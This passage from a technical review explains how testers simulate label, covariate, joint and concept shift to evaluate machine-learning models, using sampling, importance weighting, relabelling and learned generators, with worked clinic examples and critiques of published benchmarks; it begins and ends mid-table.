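| Well, not coughing | 7,200 | 38% | 0.53 | 8.8% | 633 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | | | 1,667 |

The cough rule is right about 933 of the 1,667 people, which is the 56% accuracy expected for this target.

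With richer inputs, the tester can't count every combination. If there is a labelled sample from the deployment, domain classifiers can estimate the weights. Nodet, Lemaire and colleagues (2023), in *Biquality Learning*, split the weight into two ratios:

w(x,y) = Q(y)/P(y) × Q(x|y)/P(x|y)

Nodet and colleagues get the first ratio by counting the cases in each class. For the second, they train a separate domain classifier within each class. If this classifier, trained on equal numbers of source and target cases, gives an ill patient a 75% chance of coming from the target, the ratio for that patient is 75/25 = 3. They use the weights to correct training data, but a tester can use the same weights to select test cases. A tester with no target sample can choose the weights, as in the sampling schemes for the other two kinds of shift.

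### Weighting instead of discarding

Acceptance sampling threw away more than 8,000 of the 10,000 people, but the tester can keep them all by using weights, as in the covariate-shift example. The weighted accuracy is (800 × 2.25 + 7,200 × 0.528) / 10,000 = 56%, the same as before.

The effective sample size measures how much precision the unequal weights cost. It is the number of equally weighted cases that would give about the same precision:

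effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The table compares the clinic's targets. The last row is the joint shift mentioned earlier, in which the cough rate among ill patients halves but the overall shares of ill and coughing patients stay the same.

| Target | Largest weight | Cases kept by sampling | Effective sample size with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | 5 | 2,000 | 3,600 (36%) |
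| Covariate shift | 1.92 | 5,200 | 7,700 (77%) |
| Joint shift | 6 | 1,667 | 5,280 (53%) |
| Joint shift with unchanged marginals | 3 | 3,333 | 9,000 (90%) |

With weighting, the outbreak takes the most data to simulate and one of the joint shifts takes the least. Larger weights require more data, and the outbreak needs large ones because it is a label shift that multiplies the number of ill people by five.

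Weighting also did better than sampling every time. It always does when the weights are known, because if no weight exceeds M, the average squared weight can't exceed M either, so the effective sample size is at least as large as the 1/M of the pool that sampling keeps. But the formula for effective sample size is only a guide, since it doesn't account for which cases the model gets wrong. For the joint shift, the estimate of the cough rule's accuracy is about as precise as it would be with 4,700 equally weighted cases, because the rule is wrong about all 200 people with the largest weight.

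A sampled test set is still better for methods that need a whole batch, or when someone wants to look through the cases.

Weights can also correct for labels that are missing in a systematic way. A hospital knows a patient's level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, only if a doctor ordered the test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, consider a model about to move to a new hospital when the old hospital's labels have gaps of this kind. Let D be 1 if a source case has a label and 0 otherwise, let π(x) be the chance that a case with input x has one, and let L be the model's loss on the case, such as 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Then the expected loss in the target is the source average of

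Q(x)/P(x) × D/π(x) × L

The first factor corrects for the covariate shift and the second for the missing labels. Suppose the clinic examines 80% of the people who cough and only 10% of the others, and the tester wants the model's accuracy in the covariate-shift target, which is 64%. The 2,820 examined people give these estimates:

| Correction | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 48% |
| Missing labels only | 80% |
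| Covariate shift only | 38% |
| Both | 64% |

Correcting only for the missing labels recovers the accuracy in the source. Correcting only for the shift makes the estimate worse than no correction, because people who cough were already over-represented among those examined.

In practice the tester has to estimate both factors, and errors in them carry over to the result. Ulichney and Coston therefore train a second model to predict the loss from the input, average its predictions over unlabelled inputs from the target, and use the weighted source cases only to correct those predictions. They tested this on records from US intensive care units, with one hospital as the source and three with different patients as targets. They simulated the outcomes so that the true answer was known. Older patients had a higher risk but were less likely to have a label. The new estimator had the least bias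 in all three targets, while plain weighting with both factors was noticeably biased. The new estimator's typical error was also among the lowest, though in some hospitals a method that corrected for only one of the problems did about as well.

The estimator assumes that P(Y|X) stays fixed and that the chance of having a label depends only on recorded inputs. When Ulichney and Coston let P(Y|X) change, every method they compared became more biased as the change grew. The estimator is therefore suited to covariate shift with incomplete labels. For a joint shift, the weights must also depend on the label, so the tester needs labelled target cases or a further assumption about the shift.

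### Joint shifts with a simple structure

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, propose one such assumption, called sparse joint shift. The label and a few features can change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few, stays fixed:

Q(other features | chosen features, y) = P(other features | chosen features, y)

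The weight then depends only on the label and the chosen features. Label shift is the special case with no chosen features, and covariate shift in a few features is another.

To make a sparse joint shift, the tester decides how common each combination of label and chosen feature should be, then draws cases at random within each combination. Chen and colleagues did this with records of COVID-19 tests. In the source, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. In the target, 50% of younger people and 80% of older people tested positive, to imitate a variant that is more dangerous for the old. The age mix stayed the same, so the weights are 2 for older positives, 0.33 for older negatives, 1.25 for younger positives and 0.83 for younger negatives. A tester could make this shift by acceptance sampling and keep half the pool.

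Chen and colleagues then estimated the model's change in accuracy without using the target's labels. The true change was 15.5 percentage points. Their method, SEES, gave 16.7, while black box shift estimation, which assumes label shift, gave 26.3, and a method that assumes covariate shift gave 1.6. On natural shifts between US states and between years, SEES usually had smaller errors than both. The exception was health insurance, where one version of SEES had a typical error of 2.2 points, compared with 2.1 for black box shift estimation.

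SEES works only if the unshifted features differ enough between classes to reveal how the labels shifted. Its errors generally grew as more features shifted together with the label. Some restriction of this kind is necessary, because unlabelled inputs can't reveal a change in the labels alone.

Factorizable joint shift allows changes in all the features but restricts how they combine with the label. He, Yang and Wang (2022), in *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift*, define it as a shift whose weight is a product of one factor for the input and one for the label:

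w(x,y) = u(x) v(y)

He and colleagues give the example of predicting people's health from their wealth using hospital data. Unhealthy people are over-represented in the hospital because they need treatment, and rich people because they can get it more easily. If these two biases act independently, the weights that turn the hospital's patients into the general population are factorizable. On artificial data built this way, their method performed nearly as well as a model trained on the target, while methods that assumed label shift or covariate shift did no better than making no correction.

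Tasche (2026) proves in *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* that every factorizable joint shift is a label shift followed by a covariate shift, or the other way round. Earlier work had observed this, and his proof also covers numerical labels such as prices. A tester can therefore produce a joint shift by applying the two simple sampling schemes one after the other.

Suppose the clinic has an outbreak and also opens its service for people who cough. The tester first keeps all 1,000 ill people and 1,000 of the well ones, which gives 1,000 people who cough and 1,000 who don't. Then the tester keeps everyone who coughs and a random third of the rest:

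| | Pool | After sampling on the label | After sampling on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, coughing | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Ill, not coughing | 200 | 200 | 67 |
| Well, coughing | 1,800 | 200 | 200 |
| Well, not coughing | 7,200 | 800 | 267 |

The share of coughers who are ill has risen from 30.8% to 80%, and the share of ill people who cough has risen from 80% to 92%. Both conditional probabilities have changed, although each step was a kind of biased sampling that Zha and colleagues recommend.

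Two steps like these can't produce every joint shift. In the source, the odds of coughing are 4 to 1 among the ill and 1 to 4 among the well, so they are 16 times as high among the ill. A factorizable shift always keeps that ratio at 16. In the clinic's joint-shift target, the ratio is 1.8 because the new strain and the hay fever made a cough a much weaker sign of illness. The tester therefore has to set the four weights separately.

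This matters when a tester knows only the new share of coughers and the new prevalence. The tester can match both by alternately rescaling the classes to the right prevalence and the inputs to the right share of coughers until both are right. The result is factorizable. For 50% coughing and 30% ill, it contains 26.7% ill and coughing, 3.3% ill and not coughing, 23.3% well and coughing, and 46.7% well and not coughing. The cough rule is 73% accurate on this population but 56% accurate on the joint-shift target, which has the same prevalence and share of coughers, so knowing both marginals is not enough to choose the right test set.

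The tester can learn even less from unlabelled target inputs alone because, as Tasche notes, many factorizable shifts can match the same input distribution. He et al. ran into this problem too. Their method could have fitted the whole change with u(x) alone, without using the labels, so they restricted u(x) to a few values.

Generalized label shift covers changes in class proportions that come with changes in the inputs that are irrelevant to the label. It requires a summary of the input, Z, that contains everything the input reveals about the label, and it holds P(Z|Y) fixed. Suppose half of a pool of handwritten digits are red and half are green, with no link between colour and digit, and 10% are sevens. Z is then the digit's shape. To simulate a target with 90% red digits and 30% sevens, the tester multiplies a weight for the colour by a weight for the class. A red seven has the largest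 weight, (0.9/0.5) × (0.3/0.1) = 5.4, so the tester can keep about 19% of the pool. The change in colours alters the distribution of images within each class, so this isn't an ordinary label shift.

Many image benchmarks change how often a background goes with a class, which again takes only sampling. Suppose a pool has 1,000 photographs of cows, 900 of them on grass and 100 on sand, and 1,000 of camels with the proportions reversed. A classifier that looks only at the background scores 90%. The weight for each combination is

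w = Q / P

To show each animal equally often on each background, the tester keeps all 200 photographs with an unusual background and 200 of the others. The background classifier scores 50% on these 400. To reverse the original proportions, the tester can keep only 222 photographs, on which the classifier scores 10%.

If the tester hasn't recorded the backgrounds, clusters found by an algorithm can be used instead. Nodet and colleagues divided each class into clusters of similar cases, kept every case in the larger half of the clusters, and kept as few as one in a hundred cases from the smaller ones. This changes P(X|Y) without creating new cases.

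If every input in a pool has only one possible label, no method of sampling from it can change P(Y|X). For example, if anyone can tell whether a photograph shows a cow or a camel, whatever the animal is standing on, each photograph has the same label before and after sampling, so the shift is strictly a covariate shift. It looks like a joint shift only if each photograph is described by its background.

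### New labels for old inputs

To simulate concept shift, the tester has to relabel such inputs, which removes no cases from the test set. For example, when the health authority lowers its threshold for a diagnosis, the tester changes "well" to "ill" for everyone in the clinic's pool of 10,000 who meets the new criteria.

Relabelling is easy when the label comes from an explicit rule. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, built a benchmark of this kind, RuleShift-Bench, from mobile-money transactions, census records, network traffic and a citation network of scientific papers. Each dataset starts with a rule that defines the label and goes through revisions of seven types:

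| Revision | Example |
|---|---|
| Move a threshold | "Above the 75th percentile" becomes "above the 60th" |
| Add a condition | "A" becomes "A and B" |
| Remove a condition | "A and B" becomes "A" |
| Change the logic | "A or B" becomes "A and B" |
| Change a relation | The rule follows a different link between records |
| Return to an old rule | The rule changes and later changes back |
| Mix two changes | The rule and the distribution of the data both change |

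A revised threshold affects only the cases between its old and new values. If a rule consists only of the threshold in the table, 15% of cases get a new label. Across the first five types of revision, about 11% of the historical records changed label on average. A model trained on the old labels was 82.7% accurate under the new rules, compared with 92.8% for one retrained after full relabelling.

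The number of changed labels explains most of that drop. A model with 92.8% accuracy under the old rule and evenly spread errors would fall to 83.6% if 10.8% of the labels flipped. A tester who can run both rules on the pool can predict roughly how much a revision will lower accuracy before testing any model. The test adds information about whether the flipped cases were easy or hard for the model.

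A tester who has no new labelling rule to apply can invent one. Nodet and colleagues train a decision tree, which divides the inputs into regions, and swap the classes in the regions with the most uniform labels. In a three-class problem, for example, every case of class 1 in a swapped region becomes class 2, every 2 becomes 3 and every 3 becomes 1. They swap whole regions because swapping random cases would mix the classes together, which resembles careless labelling more than a new concept.

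The researchers applied this relabelling and their cluster sampling to the training data of 36 datasets and measured performance with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Without correction, the average kappa over all levels of severity was about 0.70 with cluster sampling and between 0.46 and 0.49 with relabelling. The best corrections raised kappa by at most 0.01 with cluster sampling. With relabelling, they raised it by up to 0.14 when there was plenty of trustworthy data, but not at all when there was little. These results don't show which kind of shift is more harmful in general, because the researchers chose how severe to make each one, and swapping the labels in the most uniform regions is close to a worst case.

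Real changes of definition are rarely so drastic, and many don't come with a rule that a computer can apply. If a platform changes what counts as offensive, the tester has to ask annotators to relabel the old comments under the new guidelines. Lamaakal likewise leaves ambiguous cases to people. Relabelling by annotators takes work but doesn't require a learned generator.

Sampling and relabelling together can produce any joint distribution Q(x, y) over the inputs already in the pool, but they can't add new inputs. The tester samples inputs in the proportions Q(x), then draws a label for each one from Q(y|x).

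### Where the pool runs out

Acceptance sampling needs a largest weight M, and there isn't one if the target contains cases that the source never produces. If nobody in the clinic's pool has both a rash and a cough, reweighting the pool cannot produce such a patient. Tasche assumes that everything possible in the target is also possible in the source, which he calls a rather strong assumption. Nodet and colleagues acknowledge that their cluster sampling only makes some groups rarer, which is easier for a model to handle than groups it has never seen.

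A small group can limit the size of the test set even if it isn't empty. Only 200 people at the clinic are ill without coughing. If a new strain without a cough spread until such patients made up 60% of the total, their weight would be 30 and the tester could keep only 333 people. Sampling with replacement could make the test set larger, but only by repeating the same 200 people.

Adding features makes this much worse. Ten yes-or-no features and two classes give 2¹⁰ × 2 = 2,048 combinations, so a pool of 10,000 averages fewer than five cases per combination. Since some combinations are far more common than others, many will be empty. With 20 features there are about two million combinations, and nearly all must be empty.

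This limit applies to covariate shift too. Suppose the clinic records ten unrelated symptoms, and each rises from 26% to 50% of patients. The weights multiply, so the largest is 1.92¹⁰, or about 690, and sampling would leave about 14 of the 10,000 people. Weighting would give an effective sample size of about 730. Sampling left 1,667 people for the joint shift in a single symptom, so the number of features that shift can matter far more than whether P(Y|X) changes.

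A sparse joint shift avoids most of the problem. If only a yes-or-no label and one yes-or-no feature change, the tester has four combinations to fill, however many other features the cases have. A tester can also use a smooth rule, such as exponential tilting with a term for the label, instead of setting a weight for every combination. Both approaches limit the joint shifts a tester can make, which is harmless only if the real shift is about as simple.

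Finally, a tester can't select directly on an attribute that wasn't recorded. Suppose a hospital's new scanner makes tumours look fainter, and a few scans in the pool already came from that type of scanner. If nobody recorded which scanner took each image, the tester can't pick those scans out directly. Annotators may be able to recover some missing attributes by looking at the cases, as with the backgrounds of photographs. With a labelled sample from the new scanner, the tester could also use a domain classifier to find similar images. If the pool contains no scans from that type of scanner, the tester has to collect some, alter existing images to imitate them, or generate new ones.

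## Making shifts with learned generators

A learned generator learns from existing cases how to produce new ones. It can help when sampling from the pool isn't enough because the pool has too few cases of the kind the target needs, or none. For rare cases, the generator only has to fill gaps between the cases it learned from. To produce cases unlike any in the pool, it needs another source of information, such as a much larger collection of images.

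Suppose only 20 of the clinic's 10,000 patients are over 80, and the cough rule is right about 12 of them. Its accuracy in this group is 60%, with a margin of error of about 21 points. A generator trained on the whole pool can produce 2,000 synthetic patients over 80, which reduces the margin due to sampling to about 2 points. This helps if people over 80 resemble slightly younger patients in the ways the generator has learned. If the illness causes fewer coughs after 80, the new score may be precise but wrong, and the only evidence of the error would be in the data from the 20 real patients.

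### 3S Testing

For tables, van Breugel, Seedat and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose a method called 3S Testing. It has five steps:

1. Train a conditional generator on the labelled test set. Such a generator fills in the missing columns of a record when the tester supplies the others. The paper uses CTGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN) for tables, in which one network produces records and a second tries to tell them from real ones.
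2. Choose which variables to shift and give them a new distribution. If nothing is known about the deployment, the tester can move the average of a numerical variable or change the log-odds of a yes-or-no variable. At the clinic, adding 2.2 to the log-odds of illness raises the prevalence from 10% to 50%. If the tester knows something about the target, such as the ages and sexes of its patients, those values can be used directly.
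3. Draw values of the chosen variables from the new distribution, and let the generator fill in the rest of each record.
4. Score the model on the generated records.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other sizes of shift, to see how quickly performance changes.

If C stands for the chosen variables and R for the rest, the generated records follow

Q(C,R) = Q(C) P(R|C)

The choice of C determines the kind of shift:

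| Variables the tester shifts | What the generator fills in | Kind of shift |
|---|---|---|
| The label | All inputs | Label shift |
| All inputs | The label | Covariate shift |
| Some inputs | The other inputs and the label | Covariate shift |
| The label and some inputs, together | The other inputs | Usually joint shift |

Shifting only some inputs is still a covariate shift because the importance weight, Q(C)/P(C), depends only on the inputs. The last row is the sparse joint shift described earlier.

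Acceptance sampling with the same weights has the same target distribution. With unlimited data and a perfect generator, the two methods would give equivalent test sets. Van Breugel and colleagues accept that sampling works in theory, but object that it gives noisy scores when the cases it favours are scarce. Their argument for a generator therefore depends on how much data the pool has where the target distribution puts most of its weight, so 3S Testing doesn't support the view that joint shifts in particular need a learned generator.

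The paper does not cover concept drift. The generator learns from the old data which labels go with which inputs, so it would reproduce the old definition of illness. To simulate a new definition, the tester still has to relabel the data.

To estimate uncertainty, the tester trains several generators from different random starting points and scores the model on data from each. The estimate is the average score, and the interval extends two standard deviations on either side. In tests on subgroups, ensembles of five or ten generators gave narrower intervals than resampling the real test data, and the intervals contained the true value more often. For groups of fewer than ten real cases, the intervals were 10 to 20 points wide, which van Breugel and colleagues treat as a sign that the tester should collect more data. But because all the generators learn from the same records, they can produce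 similar scores that are all wrong if, for example, those records contain nothing about how the illness changes after age 80.

### How well 3S Testing predicted performance

The first shift experiment used five datasets, on census incomes, hospital patients, bank customers, drug use and prostate cancer. Van Breugel and colleagues moved the average of one feature to different positions across its range and compared each method's estimate of accuracy with the accuracy on a shifted target. On the census data, the average error was 2.6 points for 3S Testing, 5.9 points for adding the shift to that feature in the real records, and 15.9 points for rejection sampling (another name for acceptance sampling). On the other four datasets, rejection sampling was off by 19 to 25 points.

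The "true" shifted targets also came from rejection sampling, but from a much larger set of real records. The experiment therefore relies on rejection sampling being accurate when data is plentiful, and tests whether a generator does better than sampling when the pool is small.

The size of the sampling errors is also hard to explain by a shortage of test cases alone. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, an average error of 16 points is about what chance would produce with four test cases. Mild shifts leave many more usable cases, yet sampling did no better on them. In the prostate cancer data, its error was 23.6 points for mild shifts and 20.3 and 18.6 for large shifts in the two directions. Something else probably contributed, such as errors in the estimated densities used to compute the weights.

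The second experiment used a real change of population. The researchers trained models on US records to predict whether prostate cancer patients would die, then estimated how well the models would perform on UK patients. They drew values for a few features from the UK distributions, and a generator trained on US data filled in the rest. On a scale from 0 to 1, the mean error of the estimated performance was 0.023, compared with 0.180 for rejection sampling from the US records and 0.258 for the unshifted US test set. Three other methods had errors of 0.201 to 0.249, although they used complete unlabelled UK records.

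These averages hide large differences between models. For four of the seven models listed, including logistic regression and a neural network, rejection sampling was off by 1 to 10 points, with an average error of 5.8 points, against 3.0 for 3S Testing. For the other three (random forests, bagging and nearest neighbours), it was off by 21 to 37 points. Such models often score almost perfectly on their own training cases, so one possible explanation is that the sampled records included some training data. In that case, the generator's real advantage would be closer to the 2.8-point difference on the first four models.

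With only one UK feature, the estimate was poor because the remaining columns did not depend on that feature in the same way in both countries. It improved as the researchers added features, up to four. They had balanced both datasets so that half the patients in each died, although 94% of the original US patients survived. The experiment therefore does not test how well the method works when death rates differ.

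A similar experiment shifted from COVID-19 patients in the south of Brazil to patients in the north. 3S Testing had an average error of 0.045, compared with 0.142 for rejection sampling and 0.226 for the unshifted test set. But for the neural network, 3S Testing was off by 0.178, while one of the methods that used unlabelled target records was off by 0.033.

### Moving through an image generator's latent space

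A tester can shift a column of a table, such as age, but an image has only pixels. In *Control+Shift* (Friedman and Chowers, 2024), the tester instead shifts the latent code, which is the set of random numbers that a generator turns into an image of a given class, such as a dog. A small change in the code makes a small change in the image. The tester can therefore draw training images from one region of codes and test images from another, and choose how far apart the regions are.

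Friedman and Chowers used a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step. They imitated CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ten classes of the larger ImageNet collection. They made three shifts:

- **Extend:** the training codes cover half of a sphere, and the test codes cover a larger part of it.
- **Overlap:** both sets cover half of the sphere, but the test half is turned by a chosen angle.
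- **Truncation:** the training codes stay near the centre of the latent space, and the test codes spread further out.

A shift's intensity here means the share of the test region that lies outside the training region. For the overlap shift, this is the angle of the turn divided by 180 degrees, so a 45-degree turn has an intensity of 25%.

Every type of classifier tested lost accuracy as the shift grew, even though the images looked much the same to people. Randomly altering the training images helped, but accuracy still fell by around 10 points. Doubling the number of training images from the same region of the latent space made almost no difference, but training on images from the whole space removed the drop. Convolutional networks, which are designed for images, lost less accuracy than the other architectures. The loss was roughly proportional to the average distance between a test image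 and the nearest training image.

The training images also came from the generator, so its general style can't explain the drop in accuracy. Artefacts that get worse with distance from the centre are harder to rule out as a cause. The widest truncation shift produced such strong artefacts in the ImageNet images that Friedman and Chowers usually left it out. Weaker artefacts may partly explain why truncation reduced accuracy the most.

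The intensity measure can also understate a shift because it ignores how the codes are distributed within each region, a limitation noted in the paper. In the overlap shift, each code lies halfway between a random point on the sphere and a fixed direction. A CIFAR10 code has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions nearly all these halfway points fall in a narrow band. After a 10-degree turn, the two half-spheres still overlap by 94%, but a simple rule could separate nearly all the test codes from the training codes. A domain classifier gives a better estimate of the size of such a shift.

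The method covers only covariate shift, since Friedman and Chowers assume that P(Y|X) stays fixed. The tester directly changes P(X|Y), the mix of images within each class. The result is a covariate shift only if people would still call every image generated for the class "dog" a dog.

### Describing the shift in words

A tester can seldom tell what a direction in latent space means, but can use a text prompt to request a particular change, such as a snowy background. The review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (2026) describes this control over factors such as light, weather and background as an advantage of synthetic tests.

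A generator can change more than the intended attribute. *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) used the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion to generate images of plates in the grass. A classifier trained on ImageNet got only 2% of them right. This low accuracy may not be due to the grass alone, because plates in ImageNet usually have food on them and almost all the generated plates were empty.

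To fix this, the researchers used the ImageNet pictures of each class to learn a new "word" for that class to use in prompts. With the new word for "plate", putting the plates in the grass reduced accuracy only from 90% to 75%, while making the plates empty reduced it to 6%. Real photographs of a plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, confirmed that emptiness was the problem. The researchers then generated test sets for 23 shifts in background, weather, lighting, style and other attributes.

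Another approach is to edit real test images, which keeps more of the original. In *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023), one model captions an image and a language model changes one thing in the caption, such as the background or an object. A diffusion model then edits the image to match, and the label stays the same. Prabhu and colleagues tested four classifiers on 15 ImageNet classes that models often recognise by their surroundings. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 points, and background changes had the largest effect. A classifier also recognised a dog sled less reliably when the edit replaced the huskies pulling it with schnauzers.

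### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Earlier benchmarks of this kind mostly tested a shift as either present or absent. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) varies the shift's strength by training a small add-on to the diffusion model for each class and shift. The tester can increase the strength gradually, for example from light snow to snow that almost covers the object. The benchmark has 14 changes of weather or style at five strengths, and the researchers tested more than 40 classifiers on it. For each image, they could also find the lowest strength at which a classifier went wrong.

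*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) builds a medical benchmark by changing the scanner or the patient's recorded sex. The researchers trained one generator on chest X-rays and another on mammograms. Each generator compresses an image into a latent code, replaces the recorded scanner or sex, and rebuilds the image from the same code, which largely preserves the patient's anatomy. The researchers matched the class proportions to those in the real comparison data so that the test would isolate the covariate shift.

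All of these image methods change P(X|Y) and are meant to leave P(Y|X) fixed. They differ in how much evidence they offer that the labels still fit and that the images resemble a real shift:

| Method | What changes within a class | Evidence that the label still fits | Comparison with real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman and Chowers | Position in latent space | Assumed | None |
| Vendrow and colleagues | Background, weather, light, style, attributes | Crowd workers checked images | Photographs of one plate |
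| Prabhu and colleagues | Background, objects, attributes, style | 15 people rated 50 images | Some findings match an existing dataset |
| Dünkel and colleagues | Weather or style, by degrees | Automatic filter, tested on hand-labelled images | Similar images in a real dataset |
| Stammel and colleagues | Scanner, recorded sex or both | Generator largely preserves anatomy | Performance on real scans |

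Researchers have used image generators mainly to simulate covariate shift, one of the two kinds of shift for which Zha and colleagues consider biased sampling sufficient. These researchers needed generators because their pools contained too few suitable images. A tester could also use generators to simulate a joint shift, for example by making most of the ill patients' X-rays, but few of the healthy patients', look as if they came from the new scanner.

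### Cases the generator leaves out

A generator can produce convincing examples and still miss part of the data. In *A Classification-Based Study of Covariate Shift in GAN Distributions*, Santurkar, Schmidt and Madry (2018) trained five kinds of GAN, four of them without labels, on photographs split equally among classes. They then used a classifier trained on real photographs to label the generated ones. None of the GANs reproduced the equal proportions, and some classes almost disappeared.

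Santurkar and colleagues also found that GANs produced too little variety at the edges of a class. In one test, they trained simple classifiers to recognise smiling faces. A classifier trained on about 156,000 real photographs was 85.6% accurate on new real ones. One trained on as many images from one of the GANs was 77.1% accurate, about the same as with 150 to 300 real photographs. Generating ten times as many images didn't help. They describe this loss of variety as a covariate shift that the generator itself introduces.

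Those GANs are old, but 3S Testing also uses a GAN, and its errors can be large for particular groups. In a comparison of generators on racial groups, its estimate of a model's accuracy was off by 0.3 points for the group that made up 86% of the data, 17.6 points for a group that made up 9%, and 1 to 3 points for three smaller groups. Two other types of generator were off by 16 to 38 points on every group. A tester should therefore compare each group's size and the model's accuracy on it between the real and generated data, wherever there are enough real cases.

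Overall similarity to real data is a weak check on generated data. van Breugel and colleagues choose the generator whose records are closest to real ones by maximum mean discrepancy, a standard measure of distance. In the audit of synthetic tables described earlier, Oda found that this measure hardly changed when a generator shuffled the labels between rows. A tester who relies on generated labels should therefore also test whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same.

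### Artefacts that are themselves a shift

Generated images can differ from real ones in ways that have nothing to do with the intended shift. The tester needs an unshifted control set from the same generator, which splits the drop in performance into two parts:

total drop = (real − unshifted generated) + (unshifted generated − shifted generated)

If a model scores 80% on real images, 74% on unshifted generated images and 62% on shifted ones, then 6 of the 18 points lost are due to the generator and 12 to the shift. The drop due to the generator depends on which generator is used and how it is prompted. In *CNS-Bench*, a standard classifier scored 68% on unshifted images generated from plain class names and 74% on those generated with learned words.

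The natural control for edited images is to pass the originals through the generator with their captions unchanged. Prabhu and colleagues did this, and all four classifiers scored within half a point of their original accuracy. Rebuilding the images therefore did little harm in their test, but the edit itself can still add artefacts. The tester can check for these by editing some images towards the target and then back again. If the model does worse on the resulting images than on the originals, part of its drop on the shifted set may come from the editing.

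An edit can also look realistic but change more than intended. *Beyond Target Scores* (2026) warns that a medical image editor may strengthen signs of fluid around the lungs but also change other findings that often occur with it. It argues that the central problem is identifiability, meaning whether the generator can separate the intended factor from everything correlated with it in its training data. Testers can check for such side effects by running classifiers for the other findings on the images before and after the edit.

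### Labels that no longer fit

An edit can remove the object that the label refers to. One of the *LANCE* classes is "space bar", and changing a typewriter into a stapler leaves no space bar in the picture. If the old label is kept, a correct answer is scored as an error, as with the handwritten 6 turned upside down.

Prabhu and colleagues had people audit 50 images, and the original label was still plausible for 95% of them. They argue that wrong labels are too rare to matter much. But accuracy dropped by only 4 to 8 points. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that had been correct on about 80% of the originals could lose about 4 points from the bad labels alone. With such a small audit, the true share of bad labels could also easily be 1% or 10%. Auditing 400 images would reduce the margin of error to about 2 points.

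Automatic filters can remove many of the bad images, but they can also hide a classifier's weaknesses. A common filter uses CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Dünkel and colleagues compared this filter with hand-made labels and found that when it removed 90% of the images that no longer showed their class, it also removed 36% of the good ones. Many of these were hard cases, so the filtered test set made the classifier look more robust than it was. Their own filter, which also compares each image with its unshifted version, removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones.

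The drop in accuracy tends to look too large without a filter and too small with a strict one. The tester can report both figures and repeat the earlier annotator check on a random sample of the examples the filter keeps and another of those it rejects.

### Comparing the result with a real target

None of these checks shows whether the generator has simulated the right shift. Testers use a generator when they have too little data about some inputs, but the generator has to learn P(Y|X) for those inputs from the same data, so the problem is partly circular. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026), a review, warns that a poorly specified generator can distort conditional relationships or amplify spurious correlations. It lists detecting harmful extrapolation among the problems that still need work.

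Stammel and colleagues avoid part of this circularity. They trained their generators on images from each scanner, including the target scanners, but used no disease labels. The labels in the test set came from the original patients. The method therefore needs images from the target scanners, but those images don't need diagnoses.

They then compared the performance changes predicted from generated images with those measured on real scans. For pneumonia classifiers moved from one manufacturer's scanners to another's, the correlation was 0.93, compared with 0.30 for the best of five simple alterations, such as blurring or changing the contrast. It was 0.85 when recorded sex changed, and 0.95 when both manufacturer and recorded sex changed. For mammograms it was 0.69. The predicted changes there were usually in the right direction, but the predicted drops were too small, especially for one scanner.

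The correlation of 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the classifiers got worse on one manufacturer's images and better on the other's, and a test that got only the direction of each change right would already have a high correlation. The rankings agreed less closely. Kendall's τ was 0.49, which means that 114 of the 153 pairs among the 18 classifiers were in the same order on the generated and real scans. In 81 pairs, one classifier got better and the other got worse. If the generated scans gave the right direction for every classifier, they ordered all 81 of these pairs correctly but matched the real order in only 33 of the other 72, about what chance would give. So for a change of scanner, the test predicted the general effect on the classifiers, but probably not which of them would handle it best. The rankings agreed better for recorded sex (0.70) and for both changes together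 (0.83).

The real scans aren't a perfect standard either. One of the two scanner targets had 6,179 images but only 121 cases of pneumonia, so the score on it is uncertain. The researchers also matched the real groups by age and the share of patients with pneumonia, but a new hospital would normally differ in both.

A tester who has no labelled data from the new environment can test the generator on a past change. For example, if the hospital replaced a scanner three years ago, it now has diagnoses for patients scanned on both machines. The tester can train the generator without those diagnoses, use it to predict the effect of the replacement, and compare the prediction with what happened.

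## How the simulated shift changes the verdict on a model

The same model can look reliable under one shift and unreliable under another. The Android malware classifier tested by Zhang and colleagues lost little accuracy in the label-shift test and a great deal in the adversarial one. Between these extremes, it scored about 96.3% with apps from one or two years later and 84.5% with apps from a different collection. Half of each test set was again original cases. A tester choosing between methods also needs to know whether the best method under one shift is still the best under another.

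### Six ways to count positive reviews

González and colleagues studied this for quantification, the estimation of class proportions. They compared six methods, all based on a logistic regression classifier that sees the words in a review:

- **CC** (classify and count) labels every review and counts the positive ones.
- **ACC** is Forman's adjusted count, which corrects that count for the classifier's error rates.
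- **PCC** averages the classifier's probabilities that each review is positive.
- **PACC** applies the same kind of correction as ACC to that average.
- **DyS** finds the mixture of the two classes whose histogram of classifier scores best matches the batch.
- **SLD** is the alternating algorithm by Saerens and colleagues.

All except CC and PCC rely on P(X|Y) staying fixed.

The data were Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Reviews with four or five stars counted as positive and those with one or two as negative. The researchers dropped three-star reviews. Each training set had 5,000 reviews and each test batch had 500. The error is the difference between the estimated and true share of positive reviews, so 0.05 means five percentage points.

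To make label shifts, the researchers sampled on the label. They varied the share of positive reviews from 2% to 98% in training and from 0% to 100% in the test batches, and tried every combination. To make covariate shifts, they kept the share of positive reviews the same in training and test but changed the mix of books and electronics. This leaves P(Y|X) fixed as long as the text shows which kind of product the review is about. The table gives the average errors at the largest shifts, with balanced classes for the covariate shifts:

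| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift, electronics to books | Covariate shift, books to electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
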